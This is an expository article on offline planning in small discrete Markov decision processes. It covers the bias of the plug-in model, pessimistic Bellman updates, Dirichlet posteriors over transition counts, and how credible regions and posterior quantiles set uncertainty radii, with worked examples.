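# Dirichlet posteriors over transition probabilities and pessimistic planning in small discrete MDPs

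## Planning from a fixed dataset when transition probabilities are unknown

A Markov decision process (MDP) models a sequence of decisions made under uncertainty. At each step, a decision-maker observes which of several states the system is in, chooses an action and collects a reward. The system then moves at random to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. If these probabilities are known, a planner can compute the best way to act. Often they are unknown, and the planner has to work from a log of past decisions and what followed each one.

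A planner can count how often each action in each state led to each next state in the dataset. From these counts it can build a Dirichlet posterior, a probability distribution over the unknown transition probabilities. A pessimistic planner then lowers its estimate of an action's value wherever that distribution is wide.

### States, policies and values

A finite discounted MDP has finite sets of states and actions, and a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. Each pair $(s,a)$ has a vector of transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$ over the next states $s'$. A discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$, makes a reward one step later worth $\gamma$ times as much. The MDP is tabular if it has few enough states and actions that a computer can store a separate probability and count for each transition.

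A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each state. Its value function gives, for each starting state, the expected sum of discounted rewards from following the rule. The values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman optimality equation:

$$V^*(s)=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

In words, a state's value is the reward of its best action plus the discounted average value of the states that action leads to. Value iteration starts from any guess at the values, such as all zeros, computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state, and repeats with the results as the next guess. Each round is called a Bellman update and multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.9$ fifty rounds leave at most about half a percent of the initial error. In *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015) trace almost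 all methods for solving an MDP to value iteration or to policy iteration, a related method that alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it.

From here on, we assume that the rewards are known and only the transition probabilities are unknown, which simplifies the problem but keeps its harder half. Mannor, Simester and colleagues (2007) point out in *Bias and Variance Approximation in Value Function Estimates* that a fixed policy's value is linear in the rewards, so unbiased errors in the rewards alone average out. The value is not linear in the transition probabilities, because they apply again at every later step. Errors in them can therefore bias the estimated value as well as increase its variance, especially when $\gamma$ is close to one.

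### Learning without trying anything

Planning from a fixed dataset is called offline reinforcement learning. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) compares it with two settings where data is easier to get. With a simulator, the learner can sample any state and action it chooses. In online learning, it acts in the real system and can explore whatever it is unsure about. An offline learner has only a static dataset and can't collect more data.

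The usual reason for accepting that restriction is that the system includes people. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, give clinical trials, online education and recommendation systems as examples, because accurate simulators of patients or students are hard to build and experimenting on real ones can do harm. Planning from a log of normal operations avoids that risk.

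For a tabular MDP with known rewards, the dataset is a list of records $(s,a,s')$, where $s$ is the state, $a$ is the action taken there, and $s'$ is the next state. The actions need not come from a single fixed policy. In *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) allow the data collector to choose actions arbitrarily, even adaptively, provided that the next states came from the MDP.

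Two counts summarise such a list. The visit count $n(s,a)$ is the number of times action $a$ appears in state $s$, and $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of those times that led to $s'$. Dividing one by the other gives the observed frequency:

$$\hat P(s'\mid s,a)=\frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}$$

The obvious next step is to treat these frequencies as the true transition probabilities and run value iteration. The MDP they define is called the plug-in model, and Jiang and Xie use the older name "certainty equivalence" for planning in it. If a state-action pair never occurs in the data, the formula divides zero by zero, so the pair's next-state distribution has to be chosen by convention. One published algorithm uses the uniform distribution over next states, according to *Exact Fast Batch Simulation for Tabular Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

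### Why the plug-in model overrates the chosen policy

Suppose an agent makes a single decision between two actions. Success leads to a state worth 1 and failure to a state worth 0. In the data, action A succeeded 60 times in 100 and action B succeeded 3 times in 4. The plug-in model gives A a value of 0.60 and B a value of 0.75, so planning with this model selects B.

B may well be the better action, but four trials are little evidence, and a large overestimate is much more likely with four trials than with A's 100. An action that works half the time has a 5/16 chance (about 31%) of succeeding at least three times in four trials, but less than a one-in-a-million chance of succeeding at least 75 times in 100.

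The overestimate grows with the number of actions to choose from. Suppose ten actions each succeed half the time, and the dataset contains four tries of each. The chance that at least one action succeeds three or more times is almost 98%. When that happens, the planner picks the action with the best record and estimates its success rate at 75% or more.

Each frequency is an unbiased estimate, but taking the maximum over actions introduces bias because an action whose estimate happens to be too high is more likely to be chosen. Mannor and colleagues show this with two actions whose rewards both average zero. Each estimated mean is zero on average, with variance $1/n$, but the larger of the two is positive on average. If the errors are independent and normal, this average is about $0.56/\sqrt n$, which is 0.28 after four trials of each action and 0.056 after a hundred.

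Jin and colleagues call the same effect "spurious correlation" because the choice of action and the errors in the estimates depend on the same data. They also consider unequal counts. If all actions are equally good and one has been tried only once, its estimate varies the most, so it is the most likely to exceed the others by a wide margin. The greedy choice can therefore favor an action simply because the dataset contains so little information about it.

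In a multi-step problem, value iteration takes a maximum over actions in every state at every round. An inflated value in one state then raises the estimated value of every state that can reach it under the plug-in model, and the policy may steer towards a state that looks valuable only because of four lucky records.

Mannor and colleagues measured this bias using a mail-order firm's records, which covered about 1.72 million customers and 164 million observations. They modelled the choice of whom to send a catalogue as an MDP with 64 states and two actions. They first estimated the value of the firm's existing policy from 250 separate subsamples of about 657,000 observations each. The estimates averaged $28.65, compared with $28.54 from the full data, so the bias was negligible for a policy fixed in advance.

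They next used policy iteration to choose a policy from one sample and evaluated it on the rest of the data. The first sample had about 1.6 million observations, on average some 12,500 for each state-action pair. Even with that much data for such a small table, the value estimated from the first sample was too high by about 6.3% of the true optimum.

With a fifth of the data used for planning and $\gamma=0.98$, planning overestimated the chosen policy's value by 1.6% on average, while the policy fell short of the best one by 0.9%. In a well-sampled problem, the error in the estimated value may therefore exceed the loss from choosing the wrong policy. Evaluating the policy on separate data corrects the estimate but doesn't improve the policy. Mannor and colleagues doubted that any general procedure could improve it, because the data lack the necessary information.

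The consequences are more serious when the data are sparse in places. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) shows that a naive planner may need data informative about the value of every policy before it can guarantee a near-optimal choice. Even one poorly sampled policy that looks good by chance can lead the planner to choose badly. An online learner would try the overrated action, observe worse results than predicted, and correct its estimate, but an offline planner can't collect that data.

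### Not knowing the odds, and knowing them but not the outcome

The example involves both aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is the randomness in the transitions themselves, which more data will not reduce. Even someone who knew that A works exactly 60% of the time could not know whether the next attempt would succeed. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the success rate, and it shrinks as records accumulate. Much of the MDP literature calls aleatoric uncertainty "internal" and epistemic uncertainty "parametric".

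Ghavamzadeh and colleagues distinguish internal from parametric variation with two thought experiments. The first runs the same policy many times in a single MDP, and the variation in total reward across runs is internal. The second draws many MDPs from a distribution over the possible ones and averages the policy's reward within each. The variation among those averages is parametric.

The mail-order firm had reason to care only about error in its estimate of how customers respond, because that error affects every customer in the same direction. The randomness in whether a given customer buys averages out over a million customers.

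The radius in a pessimistic update is meant to cover only epistemic uncertainty, so it should approach zero as an action is tried more often, however random the action's outcomes are. Aleatoric randomness still affects how fast epistemic uncertainty shrinks, because an action with more variable outcomes takes more trials to estimate precisely. With success probability $p$, a single outcome has variance $p(1-p)$, and the observed frequency after $n$ trials has variance $p(1-p)/n$. For A, the estimates from the observed frequencies are 0.24 for a single outcome and 0.0024 for the observed frequency.

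### Subtracting a radius

The pessimistic Bellman update replaces the estimated next-state value with a lower one:

$$Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\Big(\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')-u(s,a)\Big),\qquad V(s)=\max_a Q(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is the uncertainty radius, the amount by which uncertainty about this transition vector may lower the expected next-state value. Some papers write the penalty outside the brackets, with the discount included. Everything else is ordinary value iteration. The version by Jin and colleagues, for problems with a fixed number of steps, also clips the result to between zero and the largest reward still obtainable, since a value outside that range cannot be right.

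A rough choice of radius is one standard error of the observed frequency, which is 0.05 for A and 0.22 for B. The next-state value then drops from 0.60 to 0.55 for A and from 0.75 to 0.53 for B, so the choice switches to A. With two standard errors, the values are 0.50 for A and 0.32 for B. Any radius above about 0.9 standard errors reverses the order.

The planner still picks the action with the highest value in the table. If the radius covers the estimation error at every state-action pair, no value in the table is too high, so the planner can no longer select an overestimate. Jin and colleagues build their guarantee on this condition. However, the planner will pass over some good actions that the data barely cover.

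The standard error is too crude to use unadjusted as the radius, which has to allow for outcomes that have not yet occurred. If B had succeeded in all 4 trials, its observed frequency would be 1 and its estimated standard error would be 0, so the planner would choose B without deducting anything for uncertainty.

There are two main ways to set the radius, and *Bias and Variance in Value Function Estimation* (Mannor, Simester and colleagues, 2004) compares them. A Bayesian treats the data as given and the true transition vector as random, updates a prior with the counts, and sets the radius from the spread of the posterior. A frequentist treats the true vector as fixed and the data as random, and chooses a radius large enough to cover the estimation error in a stated share of possible datasets.

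### Sixty years of uncertain transition matrices

The Bayesian half of the idea is older than the pessimistic half. In *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities or Rewards*, a report based on an MIT doctoral thesis, Silver (1963) complained that practically all applications of Markov processes assumed exact knowledge of the probabilities. Silver placed a "multidimensional Beta" distribution, now called the Dirichlet, over each row of the transition matrix and updated it as transitions came in. The main decision problem was whether to pay for more observations before deciding to use a process, and Silver settled it by expected values, without pessimism.

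Satia and Lave's 1973 paper, *Markovian Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Probabilities*, treated the problem both as a game, in which the planner maximises against the least favourable probabilities, and in Bayesian form. It used the most and least favourable cases to provide upper and lower bounds for the Bayesian search. *Markov decision processes with imprecise transition probabilities* (1994) described each transition vector by a set of linear inequalities, a form that suits statistical confidence limits.

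In 2005 Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, gave this line of work its standard form, robust dynamic programming. Each state-action pair gets its own set of possible transition vectors, and each Bellman update uses the worst vector in the set. Because the sets are independent, the planner can find the worst case for each pair separately, and value iteration still works. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, citing Nilim and El Ghaoui, described frequentist treatments of modelling error as either very conservative or computationally infeasible, and presented the posterior as more promising.

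Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning dates from about 2020. It was a response to algorithms with neural networks, which kept assigning high values to actions that the data hardly covered. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits several groups with arriving at this remedy simultaneously, and Jin and colleagues list five other papers on pessimism from 2020 alone, including one by Buckman and colleagues. Jin and colleagues' penalty is the bonus that online algorithms add to encourage exploration, with its sign flipped. Most of the theory for small tabular problems came later. Chen and colleagues write that the fundamental limits on how much data a tabular problem requires were settled only very recently, and not yet for every type of MDP.

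## The Dirichlet posterior obtained from transition counts

A Bayesian sets the uncertainty radius from the spread of the posterior over transition probabilities. For a state-action pair that can lead to $K$ next states, these unknown probabilities form a vector $p=(p_1,\dots,p_K)$ whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. The set of all such vectors is the probability simplex. For three next states, the simplex is a triangle, and each corner puts all the probability on one next state.

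A Dirichlet distribution spreads probability over this simplex with the density

$$f(p)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{K}p_i^{\alpha_i-1},\qquad \alpha_i>0.$$

If every $\alpha_i$ equals 1, the density is flat. Values above 1 concentrate it around a point inside the simplex, and values below 1 push it towards the corners. With only two next states, the Dirichlet reduces to the Beta distribution, which is why Silver calls it the "multidimensional Beta".

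### From counts to a posterior

The likelihood is the probability of the dataset given the transition probabilities. Each record contributes two factors, the probability that the data collector chose the recorded action and the probability that this action led to the recorded next state. If the collector chose actions using only the recorded history, the first factor does not depend on the unknown transition probabilities, so it cancels when the posterior is normalized.

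For one pair with $n_i$ recorded transitions to next state $i$, what remains is $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$, the multinomial likelihood without its constant. Bayes' rule multiplies it by the prior:

$$\prod_i p_i^{n_i}\times\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i-1}=\prod_i p_i^{\alpha_i+n_i-1}$$

The posterior is another Dirichlet density, with parameters $\alpha_i+n_i$. A prior is conjugate to a likelihood when the posterior stays in the prior's family, and here conjugacy reduces Bayesian updating to adding the observed counts $n_i$ to the prior parameters $\alpha_i$. The prior parameters act as pseudo-counts of imaginary transitions observed before the data. Their sum $\alpha_0=\sum_i\alpha_i$ is the prior mass.

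*Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) uses an example with three states and one action. The true transition vector from the first state is $(0.3, 0.2, 0.5)$, and ten visits happen to produce counts of 3, 2 and 5. With the flat prior $(1,1,1)$, the posterior is $\text{Dir}(4,3,6)$. Its parameters sum to 13, with ten from the observations and three from the prior.

### Mean and covariance

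With $n$ visits in total, the posterior mean is

$$\bar p_i=\frac{n_i+\alpha_i}{n+\alpha_0}.$$

For a state-action pair with data, the posterior mean is a weighted average of the observed frequency $n_i/n$ and the prior mean $\alpha_i/\alpha_0$, with weights proportional to $n$ and $\alpha_0$. In the example it equals $(0.308, 0.231, 0.462)$, a little closer to equal thirds than the observed frequencies are. Its entries are also the probabilities the planner should assign to the outcomes of the next visit.

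That second reading gives a quick route to the covariance. Imagine two further visits. The first leads to state $i$ with probability $\bar p_i$. The planner would then add one to that count, so the second visit leads to $i$ again with probability $(n_i+\alpha_i+1)/(n+\alpha_0+1)$. The product of the two is the posterior mean of $p_i^2$, and subtracting $\bar p_i^2$ leaves the variance $\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)/(n+\alpha_0+1)$. The same argument for a visit to $i$ followed by one to $j$ gives a covariance of $-\bar p_i\bar p_j/(n+\alpha_0+1)$. In matrix form:

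$$\text{Cov}(p)=\frac{\text{diag}(\bar p)-\bar p\,\bar p^{\top}}{n+\alpha_0+1}$$

The covariances between the probabilities of different next states are negative because the probabilities sum to one. If one is higher than estimated, the others must together be lower.

### The variance of the expected next-state value

A Bellman update needs only one number from the transition vector, the expected next-state value $p^\top V=\sum_i p_iV_i$. For a fixed value vector $V$, its posterior variance follows from the covariance matrix:

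$$\text{Var}(p^\top V)=V^\top\text{Cov}(p)\,V=\frac{\sum_i\bar p_iV_i^2-\big(\sum_i\bar p_iV_i\big)^2}{n+\alpha_0+1}=\frac{\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)}{n+\alpha_0+1}$$

The numerator is the variance of the next state's value when the next state follows the mean vector $\bar p$. It is large if the action can lead to both very good and very bad states. It is close to zero if all the likely next states have the same value, because their relative probabilities then matter little. The denominator is the number of real visits plus the number of imagined ones, plus one. For large $n$ the standard deviation therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, so halving it takes about four times as many visits.

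Under the posterior, $\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)$ measures the total uncertainty about the value of the next state. A share $1/(n+\alpha_0+1)$ of this uncertainty is epistemic, and the rest is aleatoric. Because of the "plus one", the epistemic share approaches one as $n+\alpha_0$ approaches zero. In that limit, the action almost certainly leads to the same state every time, but which state is uncertain.

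The two actions from the earlier example show the effect. Success is worth 1 and failure 0, so $p^\top V$ is the success probability. The table uses a flat prior with one pseudo-count per outcome.

| Record | Posterior | Posterior mean | Posterior standard deviation | Observed frequency | Estimated standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 60 of 100 | Beta(61, 41) | 0.598 | 0.048 | 0.60 | 0.049 |
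| B: 3 of 4 | Beta(4, 2) | 0.667 | 0.178 | 0.75 | 0.217 |
| B: 4 of 4 | Beta(5, 1) | 0.833 | 0.141 | 1.00 | 0 |

With a hundred trials, the Bayesian and frequentist figures nearly agree. With four successes in four trials, the posterior still has a standard deviation of 0.141, because the pseudo-count for failure keeps failure possible. That figure depends heavily on the prior, since pseudo-counts make up a third of the posterior's total count.

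The formula treats $V$ as fixed, although value iteration computes $V$ from the same dataset. This is valid in a Bayesian analysis because the posterior is conditional on the data, and given the data, $V$ is a known vector. Petrik and Russel rely on this when they argue that a Bayesian lower bound has to hold only for the value vector the planner uses, not for every possible value vector at once.

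### Merging next states and drawing samples

To compute a low quantile of $p^\top V$, a planner needs the shape of the distribution, which the variance alone does not determine. Sometimes the exact distribution is available. The planner can merge next states that have the same value by adding their parameters, and the merged probability vector still has a Dirichlet distribution. If $V$ takes only two values, merging leaves two groups of next states, and the probability of landing in one of them has a Beta distribution.

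In the example of Petrik and Russell, one of the value vectors is $V=(0,0,1)$. The first two states have the same value, so their parameters can be combined into a single parameter of 7. The expected next-state value is the probability of reaching the third state, which follows Beta(6, 7). Its mean is $6/13=0.462$ and its variance is $(6/13)(7/13)/14=0.0178$, which gives a standard deviation of 0.133. The true value, 0.5, is well within one standard deviation of the mean.

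Their other value vector, $V=(2,1,0)$, has three distinct values, so nothing merges. The mean of $2p_1+p_2$ is $11/13=0.846$, and the variance formula gives a standard deviation of $3/13=0.231$, but the distribution is no longer a Beta. The planner can approximate it by sampling. For each posterior sample $p$, it draws an independent Gamma variable for each next state, with shape $\alpha_i+n_i$ and a common scale, and divides each by their sum. It then computes $p^\top V$ for each sample and sorts the results. The merging rule follows from this Gamma construction, because the sum of independent Gamma variables with the same scale is also Gamma, and its shape is the sum of their shapes.

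Petrik and Russell drew 1,000 vectors for each state-action pair in their experiments. For $V=(2,1,0)$, estimating the mean of $p^\top V$ from that many draws gives an error of about 0.007. Estimates of an extreme quantile are rougher because few draws fall in the tail. Drawing one vector for every pair produces a complete MDP. The spread of a policy's value across many such MDPs is the parametric variation that Ghavamzadeh and colleagues described in their second thought experiment.

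### Independence across state-action pairs

The likelihood of the whole dataset is a product with one factor for each state-action pair, so if the prior is also such a product, the posterior is too. The planner can then update each pair using only its own counts. The independence between pairs comes from the prior, and more data never removes it. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues describe this assumption as common, and recent work still makes it. *Evolving Robustness-Exploration Trade-off in Online Reinforcement Learning via Quantile Bayesian Risk MDPs* (Song, Wang and Zhou, 2026) places an independent Dirichlet prior on every pair and takes a quantile of the resulting distribution of $p^\top V$.

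Independence also supports rectangularity, which lets a robust planner find the worst case for each state-action pair separately. The transition vector at one pair does not restrict which vectors are possible at the others, so the set of possible models is a product of separate sets. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, require only independence between states for their results. They allow the actions within a state to be related, which gives a weaker property called s-rectangularity.

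For a Dirichlet posterior, the set of possible transition probability vectors is the entire simplex. A planner that took the worst case over the simplex would value every action by the worst next state in the MDP, a criterion Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call useless. A usable ambiguity set must therefore exclude the less probable vectors. Choosing a smaller set separately for each state-action pair keeps the ambiguity set rectangular, but the independence of the posteriors doesn't require separate sets. Independent errors are rarely all harmful at once, so a planner could also exclude models in which every pair is near its worst case. Petrik and Russell use rectangular sets because they are simple and tractable, while acknowledging their well-known limitations.

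Because the posteriors for different state-action pairs are independent, data from one pair never change the estimate for another. This wastes data when pairs share the same probabilities, as in the Chain problem, a standard test with five states and two actions. In every state, one action moves the agent to the right with probability 0.8 and otherwise sends it back to the start, and the other action has these probabilities swapped. Suppose the data contain ten trials of the first action in each state and the posterior mean is about 0.8. With two pseudo-counts, the standard deviation in each state is $\sqrt{0.16/13}=0.111$. A model that used the same probabilities for every state could pool all fifty trials, and its standard deviation would be $\sqrt{0.16/53}=0.055$, about half as large.

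Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this pooling parameter tying. Someone must specify in advance which states belong together, and a wrong grouping introduces bias, although they note that a slightly too coarse grouping may still help by reducing variance. Other methods put a prior on the grouping itself and infer it from the data. For MDPs whose states consist of several variables, the survey reports that in some domains, learning the dependencies between variables together with the probabilities was more efficient than learning the probabilities with the dependencies already known.

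The Dirichlet also does not capture structure within a single transition vector. Petrik and Russell test their methods on an inventory problem in which the next states are stock levels and demand is normal with an unknown mean. That mean determines the whole vector, so observing stock fall to 2 makes a fall to a neighbouring level more plausible as well. In a Dirichlet model, the same observation lowers the estimated probability of every other level, including the neighbouring ones. With the demand model, we can still sample from the posterior, but we can't update it simply by adding counts.

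### The mean model does not give the mean value

Replacing each transition vector $p$ with its posterior mean $\bar p$ gives the posterior mean of the value for a single Bellman update with $V$ fixed, because $p^\top V$ is linear in $p$. Over many steps, solving the MDP with $\bar p$ generally does not give the posterior mean of the value, even when the policy is fixed in advance.

A policy's value is a sum over possible paths, and each path's term includes the product of the transition probabilities along it. If a path uses each state-action pair at most once, these probabilities are independent under the posterior, so the mean of their product equals the product of their means. The two can differ when a path repeats a pair, because the product then includes more than one factor from the same unknown probability vector.

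Benyamine and colleagues give a minimal example. There are two states, Start and End, and only one action. The agent earns 1 for each step it begins in Start. It stays there with probability $X$ and otherwise moves to End, where it remains and earns nothing. The planner knows only that $X$ is uniform on $[0,1]$, which is the flat Dirichlet prior with no data. For a given $X$, the value of Start is $1+\gamma X+\gamma^2X^2+\dots=1/(1-\gamma X)$, and its mean is

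$$\int_0^1\frac{dx}{1-\gamma x}=\frac{-\ln(1-\gamma)}{\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma=1/2$ this equals $2\ln 2=1.386$. The mean model sets $X=1/2$ and gives $1/(1-1/4)=1.333$, about 4% too low.

The gap arises because the mean model assigns probability 1/2 to staying, however often the agent has already stayed. A planner that updated its counts along the imagined path would use 1/2 for the first step, then 2/3, then 3/4, since each stay is evidence that staying is likely. Three stays in a row therefore have probability $1/2\times2/3\times3/4=1/4$ under the posterior but only 1/8 in the mean model. The mean model would be exact if $X$ were redrawn at every step, a case that Benyamine and colleagues call resampled. Offline planning usually concerns the static case, in which $X$ is unknown but fixed.

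The gap can be much larger with a longer horizon. At $\gamma=0.9$ the mean value is 2.56 and the mean model gives 1.82, and at $\gamma=0.99$ they are 4.65 and 1.98. Data shrink the gap. At $\gamma=1/2$, it falls from 0.053 to 0.012 after ten visits with five stays, which give the posterior Beta(6, 6). If each step in Start earned −1 instead of 1, the gap would change sign and the mean model would be too optimistic.

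Mannor and colleagues derived a correction for the general case, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues restate. It adds terms computed from the posterior covariances to the mean model's value and neglects higher-order terms. In the two-state example at $\gamma=1/2$, the correction is $\gamma^2\,\text{Var}(X)/(1-\gamma/2)^3=0.049$, which accounts for most of the missing 0.053.

The correction applies to a policy already chosen. Finding the policy with the highest posterior mean value is harder than planning in the mean model. Benyamine and colleagues note that the general problem is NP-hard even when there are only two possible MDPs, both equally likely, so no efficient algorithm for it is known.

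## Ways to turn the posterior into an uncertainty radius

A planner can turn a state-action pair's posterior into an uncertainty radius in two ways. It can build a credible region of plausible transition vectors and use the worst vector in it, or it can take a low posterior quantile of $p^\top V$ directly, where $V$ is its current value vector. The resulting radii are fairly close when there are two or three possible next states, but can differ by a factor of five or more when there are a hundred.

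Below, $\delta$ is the allowed probability of overestimating $p^\top V$ at a single state-action pair. To limit the probability of an overestimate at any pair, the planner splits a total allowance among them, so $\delta$ is often far below 5%. The formulas assume that any of the MDP's $S$ states can come next, so every transition vector has $S$ entries.

### Four definitions

The L1 credible region contains every transition vector within a fixed distance of the posterior mean:

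$$\Big\{p:\ \sum_i|p_i-\bar p_i|\le\psi\Big\}$$

Here $\psi$ is the smallest number that gives the region a posterior probability of at least $1-\delta$. It has no closed formula, so the planner estimates it by sampling. *Optimizing Norm-Bounded Weighted Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs* (Russel, Behzadian and Petrik, 2019) describes the procedure. The planner draws $m$ vectors from the posterior and averages them to get the centre. It then sorts the vectors' distances from the centre and takes the one in position $\lceil(1-\delta)m\rceil$. A small $\delta$ requires many draws. If a planner splits 5% equally among 100 pairs, $\delta$ is 0.0005 for each, and on average only 0.5 of a thousand draws fall beyond the cutoff.

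The worst vector in the region moves probability $\psi/2$ from the best next states to the worst one, with the factor of one half because the L1 distance counts both the loss and the gain. Russel and colleagues prove that the expected value therefore falls by at most $\tfrac{\psi}{2}(\max V-\min V)$. For the posterior $\text{Dir}(4,3,6)$ from the three-state example, the 95% region has $\psi\approx0.58$. With $V=(0,0,1)$, the worst vector lowers the third probability by 0.29, from its mean of 0.46 to about 0.17.

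The highest-density region instead keeps the vectors with the highest posterior density. Under a flat prior the density is proportional to $\prod_i p_i^{n_i}$, and its logarithm is, up to a constant,

$$\sum_i n_i\ln p_i=n\sum_i\hat p_i\ln\hat p_i-n\sum_i\hat p_i\ln\frac{\hat p_i}{p_i}.$$

The first term on the right does not depend on $p$. The last sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence $\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$, which is zero when $p$ equals the observed frequencies and grows as $p$ makes the data less likely. High density therefore means small divergence, and the region is

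$$\{p:\ \text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)\le c\}.$$

In *Likelihood Robust Optimization for Data-driven Problems*, Wang, Glynn and Ye (2013) keep every distribution under which the data reach a chosen likelihood, and interpret the resulting set as a region of this posterior. They say the exact cutoff is hard to compute, so they use a large-sample approximation. Close to $\hat p$, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12\sum_i(p_i-\hat p_i)^2/\hat p_i$. With many samples, the posterior is nearly normal, and $2n\,\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$ approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with $S-1$ degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of states because the probabilities sum to one. This gives $c\approx\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}/(2n)$, where $\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}$ is the $1-\delta$ quantile of that distribution.

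With the ten visits of the example, the approximation gives $c=0.30$, and the lowest value of the third probability in the region is 0.16. This cutoff is too large for so few visits, since the exact 95% region has $c\approx0.25$ and a lowest value of about 0.19. For a non-flat prior, the same derivation works with $n_i+\alpha_i-1$ in place of $n_i$, provided none of these numbers is negative. An unobserved state with a pseudo-count below one breaks that condition, and the density then becomes infinite where that state's probability is zero.

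The third radius uses no region. For the value vector $V$ at hand, the planner finds the $\delta$-quantile of $p^\top V$,

$$g(V)=\max\big\{g:\ \Pr(p^\top V\ge g\mid\text{data})\ge1-\delta\big\},$$

and sets the radius to $\bar p^\top V-g(V)$. In the example, $p^\top V$ follows Beta(6, 7), and the 5% quantile is 0.245. For the two actions of the opening section under a flat prior, the 5% quantiles are 0.52 for A and 0.34 for B, so the planner chooses A. Had B succeeded in all four trials, its quantile would have been 0.55, and the planner would have chosen B.

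The last radius is a multiple of the posterior standard deviation:

$$u=z\,\sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}_{\bar p}(V)}{n+\alpha_0+1}}$$

If the posterior of $p^\top V$ were normal, the right multiple of its standard deviation would be the normal quantile $z=\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$, which is 1.645 at the 5% level. *Percentile Criterion Optimization in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lobo, Zick and colleagues, 2023) uses this form to approximate the quantile with little computation, since it needs only the mean and covariance.

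The four radii give these results for $\text{Dir}(4,3,6)$ and $V=(0,0,1)$, where the posterior mean is 0.462:

| Method at the 5% level | Lower estimate of $p^\top V$ | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| L1 credible region | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Highest-density region | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Posterior quantile | 0.245 | 0.217 |
| 1.645 standard deviations | 0.242 | 0.219 |

The normal approximation is accurate here because Beta(6, 7) is almost symmetric. Both regions are more conservative than specified. The posterior probability that the third entry is below 0.17 is about 0.9%, although the L1 region was built for 5%.

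### How fast the radii shrink

The standard-deviation radius shrinks like $\sqrt{\text{Var}(V)/n}$. The quantile radius shrinks at the same rate when $n$ is large, because the posterior of $p^\top V$ then approaches a normal distribution. The number of states affects these rates only through the variance of $V$, which is at most a quarter of the squared range of $V$ for any number of states.

The L1 radius adds up the errors in all $S$ entries. Each entry has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)/(n+\alpha_0+1)}$, and the average size of a normal error is about 0.8 standard deviations. The expected distance is therefore about

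$$0.8\,\sum_i\sqrt{\frac{\bar p_i(1-\bar p_i)}{n+\alpha_0+1}}\ \le\ 0.8\,\sqrt{\frac{S-1}{n+\alpha_0+1}}.$$

The two sides are equal when all next states are equally likely, so the radius grows like $\sqrt{S/n}$ in the worst case. The sum is much smaller for an action that nearly always leads to one of three states, even in an MDP with thousands of states.

Suppose an action has led nine times to each of 100 next states, and the prior is flat. Half of these states are worth 1 and the other half 0. The total value $p^\top V$ has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.016, so its 5% quantile is 0.026 below the mean. The 95% L1 region has $\psi\approx0.28$, and its worst case is 0.14 below the mean, nearly nine standard deviations. With only two next states and the same total count, the worst case would be 0.031 below the mean. The value is equally uncertain in both cases, but with 100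 states the L1 region also has to cover errors in the relative probabilities of the states worth 1, which do not affect the value.

A transition that has never occurred follows a different rate. Suppose state $j$ has one pseudo-count and no recorded visits. Its probability then follows Beta$(1,\,n+\alpha_0-1)$, and

$$\Pr(p_j>x\mid\text{data})=(1-x)^{n+\alpha_0-1}.$$

Setting this tail probability to 5% gives an upper limit of about $3/(n+\alpha_0-1)$. The mean and standard deviation are also of order $1/n$, so doubling the data roughly halves the uncertainty about an outcome that still has not occurred. Halving the uncertainty about a common outcome takes four times as much data.

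The limit that a credible region places on an unobserved state also grows with the number of states. Such a state has $\hat p_j=0$, so it adds no term of its own to $\text{KL}(\hat p\,\|\,p)$. Giving it probability $x$ shrinks the other probabilities by a factor of $1-x$, which makes the divergence $-\ln(1-x)$. The highest-density region caps the divergence at $c$, so it allows the state a probability of up to $1-e^{-c}$, roughly $\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}/(2n)$. With 100 visits, ten possible next states and a flat prior, the large-sample cutoff allows 8.1% for one unobserved state, while the posterior's own 95% limit for that state is 2.7%.

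### The price of protecting every value vector

The number of states matters a lot for a region but little for a quantile. For large $n$, the posterior is close to a normal distribution in $S-1$ dimensions, which can be rescaled so that the standard deviation is 1 in every direction. A fixed $V$ corresponds to one direction, so the error in $p^\top V$, measured in its own standard deviations, is a single standard normal variable. It falls below $-1.645$ with probability 5%.

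Now let $V$ be the value vector with the largest standardised error. It points in the same direction as the error vector, so its standardised error is the length of that vector. The squared length is a sum of $S-1$ squared standard normal variables, so its mean is $S-1$. An elliptical region that gives a valid bound for every $V$ at once has to extend $\sqrt{\chi^2_{S-1,1-\delta}}$ standard deviations in each direction, whereas a single $V$ needs only $\Phi^{-1}(1-\delta)$.

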